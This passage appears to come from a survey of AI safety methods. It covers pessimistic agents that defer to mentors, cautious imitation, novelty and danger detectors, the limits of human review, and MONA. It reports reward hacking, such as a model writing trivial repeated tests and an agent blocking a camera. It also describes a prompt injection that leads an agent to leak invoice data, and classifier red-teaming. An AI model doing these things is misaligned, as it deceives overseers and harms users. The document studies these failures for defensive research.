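The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any series of actions. Each model has a weight, the probability that the agent gives to its being true, and the agent updates the weights as observations come in. At each step it takes the most probable models, one after another, until their total weight exceeds a share β, and ignores the rest. (This β is a number between 0 and 1, not the base policy of earlier sections.)

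The agent then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

min V_ν(π),

where the minimum runs over the models ν that it kept. V_ν(π) is the expected future reward from following π if ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting less. Here is an invented case with four models and two possible actions.

| World-model | Weight | Value of familiar action | Value of untried action |
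|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 7% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 3% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that averaged over all four models would take the untried action, which is worth 0.78 on average, compared with about 0.55 for the familiar one. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 keeps only A and B and also takes the untried action. With β = 0.95 it also keeps C, which lowers the untried action's worst case to 0, so the agent takes the familiar one. With β = 0.99 it keeps all four models, every action has a worst case of 0, and the agent hands the decision to the mentor.

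An agent with only this rule might settle into the first tolerable routine and never learn anything better, so it leaves exploration to the mentor by deferring when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts. Suppose the draw gives 0.7, the worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers 10% of the time.

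### Why it respects precedent

Let E be some event that an action can bring about immediately, such as "the agent has just deleted all the backups". Cohen and Hutter's "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem concerns the first time E happens. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time over its whole lifetime. Either the mentor takes the action that first causes E, or E never happens. Here w is the starting weight of the true world-model, and c depends on how hard E is to describe.

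The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. Unlike the twins in the previous section, which gave an optimizer a loophole, this one keeps the agent cautious.

Until E happens, no observation can favor the true model over its twin, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c. The models the agent ignores have a total weight of less than 1 − β, so it can't ignore the twin while the twin's weight is at least 1 − β.

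Misleading observations could lower the true model's weight, and its twin's weight with it. But the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If the chance were higher, a gambler could make money on average from a fair bet. The twin starts with weight c · w, so the chance that its weight ever drops to 1 − β is at most (1 − β) / (c · w), which is the amount the theorem subtracts from 1.

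While the agent keeps the twin, any plan whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor chooses.

The designers need only a bound on how much computing it takes to recognize the disaster E, not a definition of E, so that the collection of world-models is rich enough to contain the twin. E can even be "the agent has just taken an action that the mentor would never take". If the agent can compute which actions those are, then with enough pessimism it probably never takes one.

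The word "immediately" restricts the theorem, since an action can start a slow chain of events that ends in E. Cohen points out in a forum post about the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), that "taking an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, so the theorem can cover it. But recognizing that event may take far more computation than recognizing E.

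### Matching the mentor, and beating one

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls toward zero. Neither result includes a rate, so this could take a very long time.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. Suppose it has two actions, heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin, and so averages 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

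This is because the agent eventually has to match the mentor's value from every moment onward, and later rewards count less. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, an agent that strictly alternates, starting with tails, gets a value of about 0.737. It has to play extra heads to match the mentor's 0.75.

The agent in this example beats its mentor using only actions that the mentor sometimes takes. A KL limit would still restrict it, because an agent that always chose heads would diverge from the mentor by about 0.7 nats on each flip, or 693 nats after 1,000 flips. The previous section's budget of 20 nats would run out after 28 flips.

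The precedent theorem restricts who takes the last step toward an event, but the event can still happen, as the same example shows. Let E be the moment when someone watching the flips becomes 99% sure that the coin favors heads. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent in charge it is certain to happen eventually. The theorem still applies, so if the agent is pessimistic enough, the mentor probably makes the flip that finally convinces the observer. The agent has already brought the count close to the threshold, and an ordinary flip by the mentor crosses it.

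A later design is simpler and comes with a rate. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent average over its models in the ordinary way, but those models allow a large negative reward, −L, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has evidence that familiar behavior carries little risk of −L, but it has no such evidence about a new scheme. If L is 1,000, a 1% chance of getting −L forever lowers a plan's value by about 10, while the most that any plan could gain is 1. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn.

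This agent can have several mentors and learns to do about as well as the best of them. The number of steps at which it does noticeably worse grows more slowly than time raised to any power above 2/3. But the schedule in the proof relies heavily on the mentors. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, mentors would choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth through random takeovers alone.

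### Copying an expert cautiously

The same kind of pessimism can fix the weak point of the previous section's KL limits, the predictor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the expert and deliberately underestimates, giving each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the expert with the remaining probability.

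| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Swerve | 30% | 39% | 20% | 20% |
| Accelerate | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the expert | | | | 20% |

The pessimistic imitator gives accelerating zero probability, whereas an ordinary predictor would average the models and give it a small positive probability, which an optimizer could then increase.

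If the true model of the expert is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. Write π for the system's policy, ν for the imitator and μ for the expert. Since ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a, the ratio π(a)/ν(a) is at least π(a)/μ(a), and therefore

D(π‖ν) ≥ D(π‖μ).

A system within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the expert. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment produced the silent teacher, recommend using this imitator as the base policy.

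The drawback is that the system can't always act. In the driving example, the probabilities of the imitator's own actions add up to only 80%, so a system that never asked for help would use at least 0.22 nats on that decision, and about 45 such decisions would exhaust a budget of 10 nats. A system that can ask for help doesn't have to use up its budget this way.

It is hard to predict from the theory how often the imitator would have to ask for help. In a toy example from the 2021 paper, a travel agency employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

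The proof gives a much weaker assurance. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(n/α³) · (24/w + 12),

where n is the number of actions, w the true model's starting weight, and α the setting that decides which models count as plausible. If all the models in the restaurant example started with equal weight, this ceiling is about 2 × 10^50. The ceiling is finite, so asking must eventually become rare, but nobody could plan a staff rota around it.

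### Truth, computing power and a safe mentor

These proofs assume that the true model is in the collection. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption fairly harmless by including every computable world-model, but then no real computer can run the agent. A smaller collection is easier to compute with, but probably doesn't contain the true model. Cohen and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that the assumption is often infeasible for models of a human expert, and hope that a good approximation would be enough.

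*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests a practical substitute for the huge collection. An "adversary" learns a single world-model that must fit the past data almost as well as the best available model, but otherwise predicts the lowest possible rewards. The agent then trains inside that model, where it can try a new kind of lie or a new way of tampering with its feedback, and get a low score for it, before it acts in the real world. It is unclear whether this would preserve any of the guarantees, because a learned adversary might fail to find the worst plausible model.

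The mentor also has to be safe, but it doesn't have to recognize dangerous plans. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor with a veto might not see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if that supervisor would never stumble into the same series alone. Their agent relies only on the mentor not taking such actions itself.

But the mentor must be safe in the situations where the agent hands over control, which the agent's own actions helped create. An operator with a spotless record might do badly if woken at three in the morning to run a plant in a state no operator has seen. Extra mentors don't fix this. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids only what all of its mentors avoid, so adding a reckless mentor reduces protection.

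Asking for help can't fully replace assumptions, either. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a setting in which each round has some chance of an irreparable catastrophe. The chances of getting through each round multiply, so a system that is 99.99% safe in each of 10,000 rounds gets through all of them only 37% of the time. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

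The rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can both fall toward zero if the mentor's policy is of a kind that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes a system that acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor. This works only if the mentor's answer in one situation is a good guide to similar ones.

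### Every moment is new

Every action is unprecedented if you describe it in enough detail. Nobody has ever acted at exactly this second, with exactly this history. If all new events count, it seems the agent could never act.

A model in which reward stops at some moment has to specify that moment, and longer programs start with less weight. Ebtekar and Cohen measure the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads through the history and halts exactly there. A fairly short program can pick out "the first time the backups disappear". An ordinary step number in the millions takes at least about 20 bits to write down, which cuts a model's weight by a factor of about a million, so a moderately pessimistic agent would ignore that model.

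Some false alarms remain. Step 1,048,576 is 2^20, which has a short description, so a very pessimistic agent might keep a model in which all reward stops there. At that step, every action would have a worst case of zero reward, and the mentor would have to act. The reward would then arrive as usual and refute the model. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent defers in this way only finitely many times, though the number could be enormous.

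This is a good answer to the charge that the idea is incoherent. It is less comforting about safety, because a dangerous event can take a longer program to detect than a harmless one. A very short program can detect the turn of a year in raw data, while one that detects the synthesis of a new toxin might be extremely long. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the toxin would also have to call its mentor over a vast number of harmless novelties.

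### How much pessimism is enough

The theorem applies whether E is good or bad. If E is the first use of a cure, there is a twin in which reward stops after the cure, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't be the first to use it. Such an agent might also never be the first to play a move like move 37 in Go, but it could learn to play one regularly after its mentor had tried it a few times and done well. At the odds Google gave, a human mentor would play the move about once in 10,000 opportunities, and by then the agent may rarely defer to the mentor.

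Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would still beat many human mentors. They tentatively say that people "very often" fail to exploit a pattern that is 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use such patterns.

But β = 0.99 gives almost no formal safety. The theorem guarantees something only if the twin's weight is above 1 − β, which is 1% here. The designers can raise the weights by letting the mentor act alone at first, until the true model has nearly all the weight. Even then, if it takes 30 extra bits to describe E, the twin has only about a billionth of the true model's weight. Limiting the risk to 1% would require β to be 0.99999999999. So the argument that the agent is useful and the proof that it is safe rely on very different values of β, and nobody has shown that a single value gives both usefulness and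 safety.

Cohen admits in the forum post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become especially superhuman. Rohin Shah adds in a comment that the agent might end up always deferring to its mentor, which would make it useless.

A lower β might be enough to prevent one important kind of reward hacking. Suppose an agent's rewards come from operators who type them into a computer, and two models fit its experience equally well. Reward depends on how satisfied the operators are in the first model, and on which keys somebody presses in the second. An ordinary agent would have reason to seize the keyboard, at least to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives seizing the keyboard a low value, because the operators would hate it. The first model is simple and fits the data, so it probably has far more weight than a twin with an arbitrary cutoff.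 michaelcohen therefore expects that a much lower β would be enough. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument is informal.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes being pessimistic only about selected questions. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, while ignoring far-fetched possibilities, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would allow many more good new actions than pessimism about everything. But somebody must again decide in advance which dangers matter, and avoiding that decision was the theorem's main attraction.

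### Learning from records alone

Weaker forms of this caution are already common in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the value of an action that rarely appears in the records is mostly extrapolated. Because training estimates each action's value partly from the values of later actions, an error in one estimate spreads to others. Such errors can be dangerous, as with the learned sepsis policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients.

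Designers can penalize the policy for leaving the recorded behavior, as in the previous section, or they can lower the value estimates themselves. Conservative Q-learning, the best-known method of the second kind, adds a penalty proportional to

ln( Σ e^(Q(s,a)) ) − Q(s, a*),

where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, a* is the action in the records, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the recorded treatment has an estimated value of 1 and an untried one has 3. The penalty is about 2.1. If training lowers the untried treatment's value to 0, the penalty falls to about 0.3. Training therefore pushes down high estimates that the data don't support, without needing to know whether they are wrong.

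Not everyone thinks such caution is necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes NEUBAY, which keeps several world-models and trains a policy with memory to adapt as it learns which model fits. The paper proves that this approach has an advantage over conservatism in at least some cases. The approach is reasonable where a failed attempt does little harm, but the case for pessimism is strongest where a single mistake could be permanent.

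Safe policy improvement takes a more direct approach to precedent. Its aim is a new policy that is probably not much worse than an existing baseline:

P( V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ) > 1 − δ,

where V is a policy's true value, ζ is a tolerated loss and δ an accepted chance of failure. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains, the standard method departs from the baseline only where there are enough data. The designers set a minimum number of records. Any action with fewer records in a given state keeps its baseline probability, and the method moves the rest of the probability to the best-looking of the other actions. With a minimum of 50, an invented example looks like this.

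| Treatment | Records | Estimated survival | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 70% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 300 | 75% | 30% | 99% |
| C | 90 | 60% | 9% | 0 |
| D | 10 | 95% | 1% | 1% |

A quantilizer with q = 1/100 would give D to everybody based on ten patients. The safe method keeps using D but not more often, so the records on D grow slowly. It never gives a treatment that doctors never give, so that treatment gains no records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the method with a "shield", a filter that removes actions likely to break a stated safety rule.

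*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. Like a quantilizer, it caps how much more likely an action can become than under the safe policy. But the user states only an acceptable rate of violations, and the method uses the safe policy's records to find the loosest cap that stays within that rate. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data. In a test on designing biological molecules, where a violation meant an infeasible design, a moderate limit improved the search because the system wasted fewer evaluations on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee covers the average rate of observable violations, so it suits failed laboratory designs better than a rare disaster or a harm that nobody is measuring.

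*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) applies the support restriction from the coin-flip example in practice. It uses two sets of demonstrations, one safe but slow and the other fast but sometimes unsafe. The system imitates the fast expert as closely as it can while using only actions within the safe expert's support. This limit restricts which actions the system takes but not how often, whereas a KL penalty would also pull it toward the safe expert's slowness. The system did substantially better than earlier methods on a mobile robot that learned to navigate from human demonstrations.

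The ideal version of DexDICE almost certainly never enters an unsafe region, but the practical version has to use a trained classifier to guess where the safe expert's support ends. Like any other predictor of an expert, that classifier can be wrong about actions the expert never took.

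## Detecting and reporting a departure from precedent

A pessimistic agent hands control to its mentor when every plan looks bad. A less drastic option is to let a system plan freely but flag any step experts would be unlikely to take, so a person can review it before it happens. This only helps if the right steps are flagged and the person can judge them.

### Conservative concepts and plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described an early version of this idea in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Suppose a person tells a system that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are not much like the examples. A conservative rule is still fairly simple but admits as little as possible, such as "all primes from 3 to 19". A rule that admits only the four examples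 would be narrower, but it isn't simple and admits nothing new.

Suppose the system has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things was poisoned, the simplest rule for telling them apart may count a burrito full of botulinum toxin as a burrito. Adding that burrito as a bad example might not teach the system to avoid ricin. A conservative rule should exclude both poisons without anyone listing them in advance, because all five good burritos were free of them. The rule still has to be broad enough to allow new burritos.

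The rule has to apply to the burrito itself and not to a picture of it, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a real case of this problem. Researchers trained a robot to put a block in a slot, and it learned to hold the block far from the slot, in a position where the block appeared on camera to be inside. The commenter thinks the researchers fixed this by adding data on the robot's joints.

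Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build the burrito with nanomachines. If the unusual plan were much better in some other way, the planner could flag the unusual step and ask the user about it.

Yudkowsky warns that strong optimization may find loopholes in what counts as conservative. The optimizer searches everything the rule allows for the highest-scoring option, and even a narrow rule may allow something dangerous. He suggests also flagging any option that is the only conservative one with the special property the optimizer was looking for. But he sees a problem with this, because every planned event is special in at least one way, namely that the system planned it.

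### Three kinds of detector

The most direct detector uses a model of experts to compute a proposed action's surprise, −ln β(a), where β(a) is the model's probability that an expert would take that action in that situation. At Google's odds of 1 in 10,000, move 37 has a surprise of 9.2 nats, so a detector with a threshold of 6.9 nats, or 1 in 1,000, would flag it.

Any mistakes the predictor makes about experts carry over to this detector. It can also fail by rating unfamiliar things as very likely. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to pictures of animals and vehicles.

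A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a probability of only about 1 in 130 trillion, but there are so many such sequences that a typical run has about ten tails. A detector that flags improbable sequences would therefore flag typical runs and miss the suspicious all-heads run. The silent teacher was a bit like the all-heads run, since each further silence was quite likely under the base model. One partial remedy is to also flag sequences that are unusually probable.

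A second kind of detector compares a description of the proposed action, usually a list of numbers, with a library of past cases and outputs the distance to the nearest one. It can also show a reviewer that case. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which differences count. For example, a payment to a regular supplier and a payment to a thief who has changed the supplier's bank details may differ only in the account number.

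The third kind looks for disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same expert records. The networks tend to agree where there are many records and to diverge where there are few. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used this to decide when a robot in training could act for itself. The "novice" acts only if

‖ā − a_E‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

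Here ā is the average of the networks' proposed actions, a_E is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance among the networks. The designers choose the limits τ and χ. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

On a simulated pendulum, the first condition alone sometimes let the novice act in dangerous, unfamiliar positions where it happened to agree with the expert. The second condition kept the novice close to positions in the records. In a simulated running task, the disagreement rule also gave a better trade-off between learning quickly and keeping the score high during training. Using both conditions was the most cautious.

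Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats familiar situations as safe. But a familiar situation can be dangerous, such as a cliff road that an expert may often have to drive. They also assume that the expert usually has one preferred action. If half of all drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, networks trained on their average may all output the same action, driving straight into it. The networks can also share blind spots, as any set of similar checks can.

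### Detectors for language models and agents

A simple substitute for an ensemble is to ask one language model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) did this with 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and also asked the model how confident it was. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, neither measure separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A system that flagged only its low-confidence answers would have missed many of its errors on these questions, which were the most relevant to safety.

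With agents, a sequence of steps can also be a problem even when every step looks ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in this last step looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable.

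One monitor records where the contents of each file came from. A file that an agent builds from older ones inherits their full histories, and the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions before the agent sends anything out. If the history is incomplete, the monitor outputs "unknown" instead of assuming the action is safe. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor checks for broken instructions, not for novelty, but a detector of new combinations would need the same kind of history.

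Commercial detectors mostly look for danger too. Anthropic uses a classifier to block actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the outside firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and that the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Such a classifier is useful alongside a novelty detector but can't replace one, because it is built to block familiar dangers such as deleting a database and would probably allow a new proof, which is unlikely to hurt anybody.

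### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a share p of actions are dangerous, and a detector flags a share t of the dangerous actions and a share f of the safe ones. The share of flags that are real is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figures for its classifier, which wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real "overeager" actions. The table applies those rates to 100,000 actions, using invented frequencies of dangerous actions.

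| Dangerous actions | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 400 | 0.2% |

A novelty detector would probably do worse, because most new actions are harmless. If it flagged 5% of safe actions and 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 1 flag in 600 would mark a dangerous action.

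People who see hundreds of false alarms stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. To test whether people read these prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

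Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the classifier its default at the time. The testers risked nothing of their own.

But other work also finds that user review is weak. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agent trouble and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to their files. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for an agent, but 114 of the 140 rules only told it to ask them later. When it asked, they often said yes, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under those rules.

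More flags can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modeling. Suppose one detector flags every dangerous action, but also so many harmless ones that reviewers perform like the tired testers. The reviewers would stop 5% of the dangerous actions. If another detector missed 40% of the dangerous actions but flagged few enough actions that reviewers stayed fresh, they would stop about 10%.

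Asking about whole plans instead of single steps may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of single prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### What a useful report contains

A flag that reads only "unusual" gives a reviewer very little information. The table shows what a fuller report might contain, using an invented recommendation for a patient with sepsis.

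| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Which step is new | Start the vasopressor two hours earlier than usual; the other treatment is standard |
| Expected gain | Estimated survival of 74% instead of 70% |
| Assumptions | The blood pressure readings are right and the patient isn't bleeding |
| Nearest precedent | Doctors did this for 40 of 2,000 similar patients |
| What would show it wrong | No improvement in blood pressure within an hour |

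The parts are more useful together. With only 40 patients, the typical error in a survival rate is about 7 percentage points, so the precedent shows that the evidence for a 4-point gain is weak. Without the precedent, the gain would sound worthwhile. The last part gives the doctor a reason to stop early. It would also be sensible to say whether the step can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends.

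Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval request.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
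| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them better also seemed to reduce unsafe approvals, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs did equally badly, each with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

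A separate recorder, rather than the agent, supplied the facts in these requests. This matters in any such report because a system that does better when people approve its plans has an incentive to describe them favorably. A recorder can supply the new step and the nearest precedent, but the expected gain usually has to come from the system's own score, which has the same problems as other high scores for untried actions.

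### How well people judge unusual advice

Reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

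The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. This is discouraging for human review of superhuman systems. However, these experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average slightly could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

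Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern. In the smaller set of results that also tested the AI alone, humans working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when an AI disagrees with them, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People mostly kept their first judgment. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

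Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and an AI disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer should break the tie. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose by about 4.5 percentage points compared with giving people advice, because the AI was right in most disagreements.

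Proposals for unprecedented actions may be right much less often. At those rates, the tiebreaker does better than advice only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. If only 27% of its proposals are good, as in the earlier example of a single passed check, advice gives the right decision 68% of the time and the tiebreaker 53%. The tiebreaker also suits questions with two possible answers, but a Go board offers so many moves that move 37 would lose nearly every tie.

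In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 doctors stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion, and 29% of its safe ones. They looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but didn't look more at its explanations. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the study shows that doctors can spot strange advice, but not that they can tell good strange advice from bad.

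Experts can also be too generous to new ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned research idea, written either by an expert or by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Before the work began, reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.8. After the researchers had spent about 100 hours on each project, the AI's average fell to 4.1, while the experts' stayed at 4.8. The final difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's average had clearly fallen more.

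Explanations don't reliably solve this. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but the 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests a reason for the mixed results. In its re-analysis of earlier studies, explanations were associated with better joint performance when people learned how their decisions had turned out, and with worse performance when they didn't.

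That is a good reason to tell reviewers what happened after each departure they approved. But they would seldom learn what would have happened after the ones they rejected, so a reviewer who rejects too many good ideas could keep doing so for years without finding out.

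## Approval in advance and teaching people the reason

The reviewers in the previous section saw proposals only after the system had been trained. Developers can also use people's judgment during training, so that the system doesn't learn plans its overseers wouldn't have approved. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Google DeepMind, whose name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

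### Rewarding the forecast instead of the result

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through at least two steps that would not have been enough separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such a plan because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In situation sᵢ, it favors the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ],

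where r is the reward for a single step, the sum runs over all the later steps j, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If an action makes a later reward easier to get, for whatever reason, training strengthens that action.

MONA replaces the sum with a forecast:

r(sᵢ, a) + A(sᵢ, a).

A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but training encourages only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

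### Ten copies of one test

One experiment had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of these tests that it passed.

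The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the rater gives 0.9 to both a thorough set of tests and a trivial set, and the model's program passes 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 and the trivial ones with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so it favors trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.09, so the model gains nothing by making its tests easier.

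After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

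The setup was rather artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the second step, for instance, the model could write a program that recognizes the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

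### Blocking the camera

Another experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. It could get both boxes in by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. If the intended solution took 6 moves and the trick took 20, the agent would earn 0.94 points for the intended solution and 1.80 for the trick, so an agent that maximized its total reward would block the camera.

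The researchers calculated how well a correctly behaving agent would do from each position and used this as the approval. An agent that combined the approval with only the next step's reward left the camera alone. Agents that planned over more steps tended to do the task more reliably, but with a long enough horizon they began to block the camera. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent fail more often, but some intermediate horizons still gave good results without any hacking.

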